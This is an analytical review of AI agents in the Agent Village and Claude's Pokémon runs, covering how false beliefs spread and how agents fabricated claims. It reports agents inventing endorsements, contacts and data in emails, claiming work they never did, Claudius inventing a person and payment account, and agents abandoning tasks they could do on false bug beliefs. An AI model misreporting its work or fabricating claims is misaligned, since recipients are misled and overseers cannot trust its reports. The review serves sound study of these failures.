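In the spring, o3's false claim that a mailing list existed had spread from one agent's message into every agent's notes. During later goals, useful information sometimes spread the same way.

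In the games contest, agents announced which games were going well, though sharing tips made little sense in a competition, and others copied their choices. Tekofsky reports that the copiers scored higher totals than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found. The review does not give scores or the number of runs. The result is plausible, since Claude 3.7 did better at 2048 than at anything it had chosen earlier, but copying could also go badly, as when Grok 4 copied GPT-5 and took up Minesweeper.

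Meanwhile, the belief in bugs kept spreading. Gemini's complaints prompted o3 to start a document for tracking bugs. During the human-subjects experiment, o3 spent nearly all its time on this document, and GPT-5 nearly all its time helping. They recorded 26 bugs, including one that supposedly made Google Drive links stop working after the sixth use. Tekofsky thinks the agents themselves were probably damaging the links when they shortened their memory notes.

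The agents checked some of their bug reports, and in the debate week they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had recorded, according to the timeline. Even the bugs they could reproduce may not have been real, because an agent that clicks in the same wrong place will get the same result. AI Digest records that in October, Binksmith banned spreadsheets for a week and asked the agents to stop reporting their own mistakes as bugs.

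*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers with no connection to the project, describes how Gemini's belief that the environment was broken spread to the Claude agents. Gemini described the faults in confident technical language and gave them names such as the "Phantom Edit Desynchronization". The Claude agents came to share the belief, and gradually stopped attempting tasks they could have done. At one point, the agents convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

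An agent can easily test a tip about a game by playing for a few minutes and checking its score. The switch to the chess API spread quickly for the same reason, since agents could see whether their moves went through. A report that a website is broken discourages testing, because an agent that believes the report has no reason to try the site. The agents seem to have accepted both kinds of message just as readily, but only acting on the first kind would expose a mistake.

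The organisers also gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent working alone. It was typically about as effective as the whole group, though Tekofsky mentions only a few such experiments, so the finding is tentative. The benefits of sharing may have roughly cancelled out the harm, or the group may never have really divided the work. In the human-subjects experiment, for example, two of the six agents did almost everything.

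### Were the later agents better?

Tekofsky's review claims that the agents of late 2025 substantially outperformed those of early 2025. Results on the Village's goals cannot establish this, because both the tasks and the conditions changed. The agents raised money for charity in April and tried to attract blog subscribers in November. The Village also grew from four agents working two hours a day to about ten working four or five hours, and viewers could give advice in the spring but not in the autumn.

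The organisers also removed agents that performed badly. They retired Grok 4 in October because it could not use the tools, and eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. These removals would have made the group look more capable even if no model had improved, so Tekofsky's comparisons between particular models are better evidence of improvement than the overall impression of the group.

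She contrasts o3, which abandoned goals for spreadsheets and invented a phone and a budget, with GPT-5.2, which had done neither. But o3 had been in the Village since April, while GPT-5.2 arrived near the end of the year and had far fewer opportunities to fail. If o3 abandoned, say, half of its goals, a model with the same habit would still complete three in a row one time in eight. GPT-5.2's clean record is encouraging, though a longer one would be more convincing. GPT-5, released between the two, shared o3's tendency to turn to spreadsheets, so the improvement did not come with every new model.

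The contrast between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is less clear. Tekofsky writes that the newer model persists through setbacks without expressing distress. Kozobarich and Horwitz agree that it was more competent but found that it had its own suspicions. It described the Village as an adversary that develops resistance to its efforts, and suspected it was in a test. Tekofsky saw this last suspicion in other agents too. Some early agents had mistaken themselves for people who could attend their own events, while later agents more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation.

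On 9 December, day 252, Binksmith explained to the agents that their problems were mostly their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this in its notes, calling its whole system of named failures a set of "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". But ten days later, it was reporting game-breaking bugs in the chess tournament.

On another occasion, Binksmith told the agents that Gemini models were especially prone to this error. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz treat this as a refusal to take Binksmith's word, but it was also a sensible test of the kind Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed in July. The volunteer could not reproduce the bugs, and Gemini 3 Pro rightly accepted the result. It then falsely wrote in its notes that it had disproved the bugs itself, and left out Binksmith's part.

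Both accounts of the Geminis rely on what observers noticed. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their essay as far from rigorous and suspect that a separate model wrote the summaries of Gemini's reasoning that viewers could see. If so, the tone of those summaries is poor evidence of whether either model was distressed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are the best pair to compare because they pursued the same goals at the same time in the same harness. Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches to Claude 3.7's eight. When the agents built an online museum about the Village's year, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 made eight. Tekofsky summarises this as Opus 4.5 working at nearly double the pace.

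The chess figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Opus 4.5 made more than nine-tenths of its moves through the API, so its total depended heavily on when it stopped clicking. If the figures of 91 moves and 15 matches are both correct, it averaged about six moves a match, so few of those matches can have been complete games. The museum figures don't have this problem, but they measure only the number of exhibits, not their quality.

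Claude 3.7 had also been collecting notes since the spring, while Opus 4.5 had arrived in November. Each model had only one instance in the Village, with one set of memories. Tekofsky acknowledges that this makes it impossible to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of its notes, and asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same belief in bugs. The organisers could have partly answered the same question about Claude 3.7 by running a new copy of it, with empty notes, alongside Opus 4.5 on the same goal.

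The other agents could also distort the comparison. Tekofsky warns that strong models sometimes lost time because of weaker ones, and that some might do better alone. The Village also tests how well models use a mouse and screen, which the early 2025 models were particularly bad at. Every goal depended on this skill, so a model that improved at it would appear to have improved at everything.

Despite these reservations, Opus 4.5 was probably a more effective agent than Claude 3.7. It led in both contests, and the museum result does not depend on the chess API. The evidence for steady improvement across the whole year is weaker. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, contributed more to the September experiment than GPT-5 or Grok 4, both released that summer. Tekofsky noted at the time that only newer Claude models had surpassed it.

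## False reports and self-deception in the 2025 records

By the autumn of 2025, AI Digest had a large archive of what the Village's agents had told one another, the staff and the public, and much of it was untrue. That November, Tekofsky's review *What Do We Tell the Humans?* collected examples of these false statements from the 16 models the Village had run so far. She thought the models should have known better in many cases, but she did not call the statements lies because nobody could be sure what the models had intended.

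A false statement in the archive can come about in several ways:

- The agent misperceives something. A Claude Opus agent went to check on a reply it had posted on Substack, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not find the comment it was answering. The page showed an icon with a "1" beside it, but clicking the icon opened an empty reply form. The agent decided that its reply was a "confirmed hallucination", according to *The best lack all conviction*, an outside observer's account.
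- The agent invents a placeholder and later takes it for real data. o3 did this with details such as account names.
- The agent exaggerates what it has done. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had completed only a fraction of them.
- The agent writes in its reasoning that it will make something up, and then does so. Some agents reported fake web addresses in this way.

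The chat shows the same confident statement in each case, so an observer also needs the agent's notes, its reasoning and a record of its screen to tell the cases apart.

### o3's placeholders

Programmers often use placeholders, such as an invented name in a form, until they have the real information. Tekofsky tested how readily the models did this by asking agents with empty memories, in a separate village, to open a Twitter account. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview from early 2026, she recalls that the Claude agents refused or stopped at a CAPTCHA, while GPT-5 kept trying. o3 could not open an account either, so it offered a made-up username and password. When agents with empty memories had to build a personal website, o3 invented a man called Alex Doe and made the site about him.

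A placeholder is harmless as long as it is labeled as one. But when a Village agent shortens its notes, it can easily keep an invented username because it looks useful and drop the remark that it was invented. In the next session, the username looks like an ordinary fact. Tekofsky reviewed the records and found that o3 would forget it had invented something, then work out reasons why the data existed. She found this habit in none of the other agents, though she gives no counts. While she was writing about it, o3 failed to find some data it needed and put "synthetic" data in its notes.

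o3 invented placeholders even with an empty memory, so its months in the Village can't have caused the habit. But forgetting that it had invented them requires a long run. The 93-person contact list may have started as a placeholder, but nobody has shown that it did.

Forgotten placeholders don't fully explain o3's false claims, which often made it more important to the group. It insisted that it had a phone the whole team could rely on, that it owned a survey account belonging to Opus, and that it had won a leadership vote in which 9 of the 13 votes went against it. If o3 were simply losing track of invented data, its mistakes should have reduced its role about as often as they enlarged it. Tekofsky therefore suggests that o3 also tended to assume it owned whatever nobody else had claimed.

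The pattern may look stronger than it was because viewers notice a false claim to lead the Village but overlook a wrong file name. Counting every false statement o3 made in a randomly chosen week would help settle this.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

Over two weeks in the autumn, while working to reduce poverty and then to create a puzzle game, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

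The timeline for the poverty goal records no replies from charities, but Tekofsky found two. Both came from Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, and both turned down the agents' benefits screener. The agents nevertheless made the charity into a supporter:

1. Claude Opus 4.1 received one rejection and understood it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the other and reasoned that, because Heifer had declined politely, it must have read and reviewed the tool.
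2. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the screener but had also "validated" it, which gave them "social proof".
3. Sonnet 4.5 began telling other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told one that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, although o3 had done that, and claimed elsewhere that a senior director had tested the tool.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener and that one or two more organisations were about to join. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes.
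5. After dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Tekofsky compares this to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. An agent passes messages to its later self through its notes, as well as to other agents. Her later account in the interview differs slightly from her review. She recalls Heifer writing that it had reviewed the tool, and thinks an Opus model misread the reply, though she says she would need to check. The review is the better source because it quotes Sonnet 4.5's reasoning.

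Opus 4.1's notes recorded both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, and the software included these notes in every prompt. The true account was therefore in Opus 4.1's prompt when it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink", meaning that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The emails about the puzzle game also contained false claims, though these did not start from a misread reply. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game across the country, and Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers used it as a warm-up. Claude 3.7 made up player numbers and testimonials from nonexistent teachers. The agents mostly began with accurate emails and started making false claims after five to ten, although Sonnet 4.5 claimed from the start to have followed one games channel "for years".

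This drift complicates the comparison with other companies' models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each. GPT-5's contained the same kind of claims about Heifer and invented endorsements, while Gemini's were all truthful, which is partly why Tekofsky called it the most honest agent so far. Gemini's record is encouraging, but an agent with an independent 25% chance of including a falsehood in each email would still send seven truthful ones about 13% of the time. Gemini also stopped sending emails at about the point where the Claude agents had begun to drift.

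### Reports of work that nobody did

When the agents took the benchmark they had designed in July, Opus 4 went through the tasks very quickly. It often described a document without writing it, or built a web page whose features did not work. It tested one such page superficially, gave up, then reported success and listed extra features it had never built.

Claude 3.7 reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had no robot and had run no tests. In the merchandise contest, it claimed to have sent promotional emails and set up Instagram and Google pages for its store. A fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

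These agents were reporting on their own recent work, so false information from a teammate could not be the cause. Clear feedback may have helped in some cases. In the games contest, Claude 3.7 recognised when it was making no progress, perhaps because a game, unlike a planning document, shows a score. But Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong even though the unchanged board was on its screen. Tekofsky says it was playing a parallel game "in its head". In its reasoning, it praised each move and described the board that would result.

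The organisers later added an instruction telling agents to do things and not just pretend to do them. Tekofsky says this helped, although it did not end the behaviour.

Gemini exaggerated less than the Claude agents and was more likely to give up on things that worked. Its belief that it was trapped shows that an agent can be fairly honest with outsiders while its notes are full of false beliefs.

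### The search through 109,000 summaries

When Tekofsky wrote her November review, the team had not noticed a "smoking gun", meaning an agent that expressed an intention to lie in its chain of thought and then lied. The false claims she had collected led the team to look more systematically. In her February 2026 report on the year, Tekofsky writes that they reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought.

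To count as a case, an agent had to express an intention to fabricate information and then do it. The team found 64 cases, in which agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken. As a share of the summaries, that is:

64 ÷ 109,000 ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.06%

This is one case for every 1,700 summaries, but the agents must have made false claims more often than that. In two weeks' work by four agents, most of the 300 outreach emails (more than 150) contained false claims. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate behind these claims, so a search for stated intentions would miss them, along with those caused by forgotten placeholders and misread screens.

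The denominator is also a problem, because agents produce reasoning even when they scroll down a page or close a window, and they usually have nothing to report then. If, hypothetically, only 5,000 of the 109,000 summaries came from moments when an agent was reporting something, the same 64 cases would be 1.3% of them. The overall rate could also hide large differences between models, and Tekofsky does not say which agents the cases came from.

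She also does not describe how the team searched, which matters because the cases are so rare. A method that wrongly flagged one summary in every thousand would produce about 109 false positives, more than the total she reports. People may have checked every case by hand, but she does not say so.

Other researchers have found this kind of judgement difficult. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a two-part test for deception. The researchers ask a model a neutral question to record what it appears to believe, then ask again under pressure and look for a contradiction. A second model, given the full facts, reviews the results. This review changed about a quarter of the labels because confusion and deception were so hard to tell apart. A quarter of the Village's 64 cases would be 16, but the settings are too different to expect the same rate.

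### Can a chain of thought reveal intent?

Even a perfect search would find only the intentions an agent wrote down, and written reasoning is often incomplete, as Anthropic warned when it released Claude 3.7. The summaries the team read can also omit parts of the full reasoning. An agent could therefore intend to mislead someone without these records showing it.

The search could also count a careless report as a deliberate one. An agent that writes "I'll create a plausible link" may mean a placeholder that it plans to replace, and then forget to replace it. The 64 cases are good evidence that agents sometimes say they will fabricate something and then do it, but they cannot show how often agents intend to deceive.

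It is unclear whether Claude 3.7 was being dishonest when it made up figures for the puzzle game's popularity. In its reasoning, it wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives the purpose of the figures but does not mention that they were invented. A person who wrote this before making up numbers would look dishonest, but Claude 3.7 might have been filling in the usual parts of a promotional email without considering whether it had any figures to put there.

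Some users ask an agent why it gave a false report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents from outside the Village, describes an assistant that presented invented test results for a trading strategy and later said it had done so "to sound authoritative". A coding agent that had faked data to make a repair appear to work said it had wanted the user to stop being angry.

These explanations are weak evidence of intent. The agents gave them after the fact, to people who were accusing them, and language models tend to agree with the people they talk to. The Opus agent on Substack quickly confessed to a fabrication it had not committed, so a confession does not even prove that an agent made something up.

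The agents' internal activity might be better evidence. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that researchers can see activity associated with deception inside a model when it hallucinates, and concludes that the model knows its answer is a guess that is unlikely to be right. Its author wanted to call such guesses lies at first, but decided against it because the model has no better answer to conceal. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI and misinformation, takes nearly the opposite position and describes these errors as the output of systems that neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive.

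The essay's account fits the invented testimonials better than the email about Heifer. Claude 3.7 had no real testimonials to draw on, but Opus 4.1 had a better answer in its notes. Measuring Opus 4.1's internal activity as it wrote the email might show whether the rejection influenced the text. AI Digest could not do this because it runs the Claude models as an outside customer.

### Lost memory, training or intent

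Lost memory explains o3's placeholders well. It also explains much of how the Heifer story spread, since most of the agents never saw the original replies. It does not explain Opus 4.1's case, because Opus 4.1 still had the rejection in its notes. However, a model may not use a fact even when it is in the prompt. Gemini, for example, could correctly describe Full Heal in *Pokémon Blue* when asked, but still misused it in battle.

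Training may also have taught the models to claim success. A model learns from scores for its answers, and a person or program that cannot check the work may give a high score to a confident report of a finished task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) offers some support for this. It tested 11 agents on tasks that could not go as planned, for example because a tool was broken or a requested file was unavailable. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then presented the answer as if nothing had gone wrong. Several created a fake file.

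Those agents had neither months of accumulated notes nor teammates spreading rumours, so agents can falsely report success without either. The experiment does not show that training caused the behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to train versions of one model with different rewards and compare them.

The third explanation is that the agents intended to deceive, and the 64 cases suggest that something like this occurs. It is less convincing as a general account of the Village, because the agents made many claims that the recipients could easily check, which a careful liar would avoid. Any charity could have asked Heifer about the screener, anyone could look for Claude 3.7's Instagram page, and Claude 3.7 could open the results of the vote that o3 said it had won. The agents could still have been careless liars. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that most of them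 did poorly when the organisers asked them to deceive one another in 2026.

AI Digest could test these explanations by making many copies of one agent with the same saved notes and changing a single condition at a time. The results to look for are:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lost memory | False claims become rare when the true record is at the top of the prompt |
| Training that rewards claims of success | Copies with empty notes also exaggerate, and versions of the model trained with different rewards do so less |
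| Intent | The agent answers a neutral question truthfully, and exaggerates less in an email when it expects the reader to check |

Opus 4.1 would be a good test subject. If a copy of the model correctly said that Heifer had rejected the tool, then wrote in an email that Heifer was deploying it, lost memory could not be the main cause of the false claim. That result alone would not prove intent, because the model might fail to consult its notes while writing promotional text. Telling the model that Heifer would also receive the email could help distinguish intent from a failure to check its notes, although mentioning Heifer might also remind it of the rejection.

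A simpler check is to ask an agent whether its own statement is true. Another post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that this worked fairly well on average, even with models that researchers had trained to lie. The method would rank a true statement above a false one about 82% of the time. The best technique the researchers tried used a model with extra training in honesty and raised this to 88%. The check should fail for a forgotten placeholder, since o3 would presumably call its invented data real. That failure would still be useful, because it would suggest that the agent was repeating a mistake in its notes rather than lying.

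The explanations can also combine. Sonnet 4.5 may have misread the rejection because training had taught it to find success in its results, and the other agents' notes then preserved the mistake. A reader commenting on *Why did my model do that?*, a post about diagnosing this kind of behaviour, recommends changing one part of a model's situation at a time and urges caution before concluding that a model is either misaligned or merely confused. Based on the 2025 evidence, memory and a tendency to claim success are the more likely causes of most of the false reports, while stated intent was behind a small number.

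### Is "self-deception" the right word?

Tekofsky says o3 "fooled itself" with its placeholders. In the same interview, she doubts that "honest" is the right word for what agents need to be, since as far as she can tell they are not being dishonest. She thinks they need good feedback to keep them on track. When she calls o3 manipulative, she says, she is describing how it appears to an observer and makes no claim about what it experiences.

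Self-deception usually implies that a person has some grasp of the truth and a motive for avoiding it, not just that they are wrong about themselves. The term fits o3 badly because, once the label had gone from its notes, o3 was more like someone misled by an old diary entry. It fits Opus 4.1 better because the rejection was still available and the false version was more useful for promoting the tool, but nobody has shown that Opus 4.1 avoided the truth for that reason.

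Self-deception can also mean, more narrowly, that an agent acts on a false statement it produced itself. This definition covers o3's invented data and the false notes that kept Claude 3.7 in Mt. Moon, and it requires no theory of what the models experience. It excludes the agents that only repeated what Sonnet 4.5 told them about Heifer.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effect, as causing people or other agents to hold false beliefs that benefit the system. The emails about Heifer would qualify if a recipient believed them, whatever the agents intended. This definition is useful for protecting recipients, since a charity can be misled by accident. It is less useful for deciding what to fix, because it covers failures with different causes. A better memory might stop o3 from forgetting its placeholders but do little for an agent that has learned to exaggerate.

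Readers have disagreed about the same question. In a discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one reader argued that people on the forum were far too quick to call an untrue statement a lie. Another thought the truth was somewhere in between, and cited the Village review.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Similar false beliefs appeared outside the Village when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report on the experiment with the safety company Andon Labs, reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March, it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family,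 and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. After realising it was April Fool's Day, Claudius recorded a fictional meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It repeated this explanation to employees and stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended.

The shop did better in its second phase, which Anthropic described in a *Project Vend* report in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. These compulsory checks made Claudius's quotes more realistic, and Anthropic counts them among its most effective changes. But Anthropic gives no count of false beliefs in either phase, and it changed the model and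 the tools together. The reports therefore do not show how much less often Claudius was wrong, or why. A second agent that acted as chief executive helped little, because it ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Claudius also remained easy to mislead. When employees were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence and later announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

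## Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on Pokémon Red, November 2025 to May 2026

The Claude stream continued throughout the Village's first year. On the stream, Claude had no teammates to pass it false information and no visitors to trick it, so almost all the false statements in its notes were its own mistakes.

By November 2025, Gemini and GPT had each finished one of the original Pokémon games and moved on to *Crystal*. Claude had made no real progress in *Pokémon Red* since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four later models (Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the middle of the game faster, then got stuck for months at the Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym, the fourth in the game. Claude Opus 4.5 took over in late November and became the first Claude model to get past both.

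Viewers kept watching because they thought the Claude stream was a better test of the model itself. Mint noted in January 2026 that GPT and Gemini may have won largely because of their harnesses. Claude had no text map of the areas it had explored, and Hershey mostly left it alone when it got stuck, whereas Zhang had given Gemini a pathfinder in the middle of its first run. However, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in about March 2026 with a harness comparable to Claude's, except that Gemini could write its own programs to find routes. A regular viewer wrote this account, the fullest of these runs, and Julian Bradshaw edited it.

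Claude's harness changed between models. Joshua Levine quotes Hershey's list of changes for Opus 4.5. The navigator could now cross water, and it no longer planned routes over tiles that spin or teleport the character. When Claude did step on a spinning tile, the software waited until the character stopped before taking the next screenshot. Hershey also removed several pieces of advice from the prompt. The new handling of spinning tiles made the Rocket Hideout easier than it had been for earlier models, so Opus 4.5's progress there was partly due to the harness.

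### Opus 4.5 and the key on the floor

Opus 4.5 had taken about 230,000 steps by the time it was working on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave in the game. Most of them went on two buildings:

| Part of the run | Steps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | about 29,000 | Overlooking a tree and some arrow tiles |
| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | Ignoring the key it was looking for |
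| Safari Zone | about 8,000 | Searching the park within the step limit |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | Working out which switches moved which doors |
| Everything else, including the first part of Victory Road | about 31,000 | Boulder puzzles |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.

Opus 4.5 played the early game well. It got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, whereas one of Claude 3.7's runs had spent 69 hours there, or roughly 17,000 actions at that stream's usual pace. Opus 4.5 could recognise doors, Pokémon Centers and important characters as soon as they appeared. It also used its notes much more reliably, and could usually repeat a task once it had written down how to do it.

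Claude's vision was worst when it thought it was close to its goal. At Erika's gym, it spent about four days and 8,000 steps walking around the building and trying to use Cut on the roof. The tree it needed to cut was often on the screen, but Claude walked past it while looking for an open path. It gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, where the only way forward started with two arrow tiles to its left. Claude knew that the lift was to its right. It visited that spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five visits. In one screenshot reproduced in *On Getting Unstuck*, it mistakes a pair of tables for the lift. When Claude returned to the gym after more than 13,000 steps elsewhere, it found the tree almost immediately.

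Opus 4.5 must therefore have been able to see the tree all along. What it noticed depended on what it expected to find, and this became a serious problem in Silph Co., an office tower whose doors open with a Card Key. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building, but Opus 4.5 had concluded that items on the ground were worthless. It usually overlooked them, although the harness put a small text label on each one, and when it did see the key, it often mistook it for an unimportant character.

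Opus 4.5 spent weeks rechecking the floors. Better notes could not help much, because they would still list a floor as searched even if Claude had ignored the items on it. Claude 3.7 had made a similar mistake with the burgled house in Cerulean City. Opus 4.5 eventually picked up the key on an ordinary trip through the building, and viewers could not tell why it succeeded that time.

### Why notes helped in one place and failed in another

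Opus 4.5 got through the Safari Zone fairly smoothly. It searched one part after another, wrote down what it had tried, and found the item that teaches Surf, the move for crossing water. Hershey had expected Claude 3.7 to fail there because of the step limit.

Claude left the Gold Teeth behind in the Safari Zone, although it had earlier mentioned Strength, the boulder-pushing move that the player gets in exchange for them. This was poor planning, because the player needs Strength to cross Victory Road. Much later, when Claude realised it needed the move, it followed its old notes back to the Safari Zone and quickly got the teeth. An earlier model might never have recovered from that mistake.

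*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5 could not work out how pressing switches in the Cinnabar Mansion affected the barriers, and it kept writing down wrong conclusions. A correct note about the Safari Zone's paths stays correct because the paths don't change, but a note that a mansion corridor is blocked may become false the next time Claude presses a switch. Such a note is useful only if it includes how the switches were set. Without that information, even careful notes would have contradicted one another, even if each had been true when Claude wrote it.

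The post calls the mansion a "multi-month saga", but Opus 4.5's whole run lasted about ten weeks, including its weeks in Silph Co., so the mansion probably took closer to one month. The post also compares finding the key there to monkeys typing Shakespeare.

Viewers often declared the run doomed and asked Hershey to step in, and then Claude stumbled on the answer. A person who played this badly would have given up long before. Because the game cannot be lost, an agent that keeps playing can get past an obstacle it does not understand. A badge is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked out how to pass the obstacles before it, and the number of steps it took is more informative.

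### Opus 4.6 and the switches in Victory Road

Opus 4.5 had been in Victory Road for about two weeks when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the stream started again from the beginning. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly a seventh of what Opus 4.5 had needed.

Better notes seem to have contributed to the later models' progress. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models' memory files after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files. It wrote down what characters told it, and two of its files covered the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including one of lessons from its own failures. One lesson was that where the player enters a maze of spinning tiles determines where the tiles lead, and another was that a particular wall was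 "CONFIRMED SOLID" along its whole length.

A note like the second lesson saves a great deal of time if it is right. Claude 3.7 had written a very similar note about a wall in Mt. Moon but kept testing the wall anyway. Anthropic also compares just one model from 2024 with one from 2026, without saying what else in the harness had changed, so the comparison illustrates the improvement in note-taking but is a weak measure of it.

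In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches, which look like round marks on ordinary squares. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many possible squares for this to work well. The model began to doubt that there was a switch at all, and it stayed in the cave for months.

*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switches. One viewer disagreed in the comments, having watched Opus 4.6 notice a switch and discuss what it might be. According to the viewer, the model often assumed the switch was an item and lost interest, and at other times dismissed it as floor decoration. Sometimes it sensibly decided to find the switch before moving a boulder, but then got distracted by a ladder or went back to bumping into walls in search of invisible doors.

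The viewer's best evidence is a note Opus 4.6 once wrote describing a switch. The note helped with the next puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory. If the viewer remembers this correctly, Opus 4.6 could recognize a switch once it knew what to look for, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. A child playing in the 1990s did not know what the switches looked like either, but by that stage would have remembered what items look like and tried the one odd square on the floor.

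The two accounts are closer than they seem. Opus 4.5 had already seen a tree on one visit and missed it on the next, so a model can be capable of seeing the switches and still usually fail to notice them. The viewer accepts that weak visual memory contributed, but thinks the main problem was reasoning.

Hershey could have tested this with copies of Opus 4.6 started from a saved position. Some copies would only describe every unusual square on the screen. Others would get a note giving the exact position of the switch and try to solve the puzzle. If the first group usually mentioned the mark and the second group solved the puzzle, the missing step would be realising that the mark mattered. If the second group still failed, the difficulty would be planning the pushes.

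### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, about 15 months after the stream began. It saw the switches in Victory Road and could partly reason through the puzzles, although its spatial planning was still slow. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots showed the switch left of the boulder, but it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep trying to push the boulder left.

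Claude got through the final battles quickly, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed seven attempts at them in its second run. After narrowly losing to Blue, the rival and last opponent, Claude bought healing items and revives, which bring back fainted Pokémon. On a later attempt, it remembered to use a revive in the last battle and won.

Hershey had changed the harness again for this model. Some of the changes gave it new tools or more freedom, and earlier changes had taken help away:

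| Change | Intended or likely benefit | What viewers saw |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for zooming in on part of the screen | Easier to make out small details | Opus 4.7 needed it to read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout, but not to see the Victory Road switches |
| A tool for saving screenshots or parts of them | A visual record alongside the written notes | It corrected at least one mistaken building |
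| Longer sequences of button presses in one step | Fewer steps and less context used | Claude could run from random battles more quickly |
| Looser limits on memory files | More room for the model's own notes | No clear effect reported |
| Removal of Critic Claude, which had reviewed the notes | A simpler harness | Opus 4.7 finished without it |
| Removal of visual hints and general advice | A simpler harness | Opus 4.7 finished without them |

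The saved screenshots helped in Cerulean City. Claude walked past the Pokémon Center, despite its "Poké" label, because it had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later Pokémon games. When Claude found the real shop, it checked its saved screenshot and worked out that the first building had been the Pokémon Center.

Removing the critic did not necessarily make the game harder. Critic Claude may have got Claude 3.7 out of Mt. Moon, but Guidance Gemini, which was partly there to catch false beliefs, had repeated some of them. Anthropic argues that parts of a harness can hold back a newer model because they make up for weaknesses it no longer has. In another long-running agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic added resets that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became what Anthropic calls "dead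 weight".

### Why Opus 4.7 succeeded

Better vision is the most direct explanation for why Opus 4.7 finished the game, because it got past the obstacle that had stopped Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announced support for higher-resolution images. The game's picture is only 160 by 144 pixels, so this cannot have added detail, but a model that processes an enlarged picture more finely might still recognise more of it. Opus 4.7 could also see the trees that the player can cut, though it did not always realise what they were, and it could dodge opponents on the screen instead of walking into battles.

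Its vision was still unreliable. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and could not work out where to use the Card Key. It left and solved the problem on a later visit.

This example also supports another explanation, that Opus 4.7 was quicker to abandon a failing approach. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* describes it as faster to break out of loops than Opus 4.5 but slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.7 was no better than Opus 4.6 at getting out of loops, this ability cannot explain why only Opus 4.7 finished. One commenter considered its willingness to change course both a strength and a weakness, because it helped inside puzzles but also led Opus 4.7 to leave caves it could have finished. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get Flash, the move that lights up dark caves, although the harness already marked which squares it could walk on.

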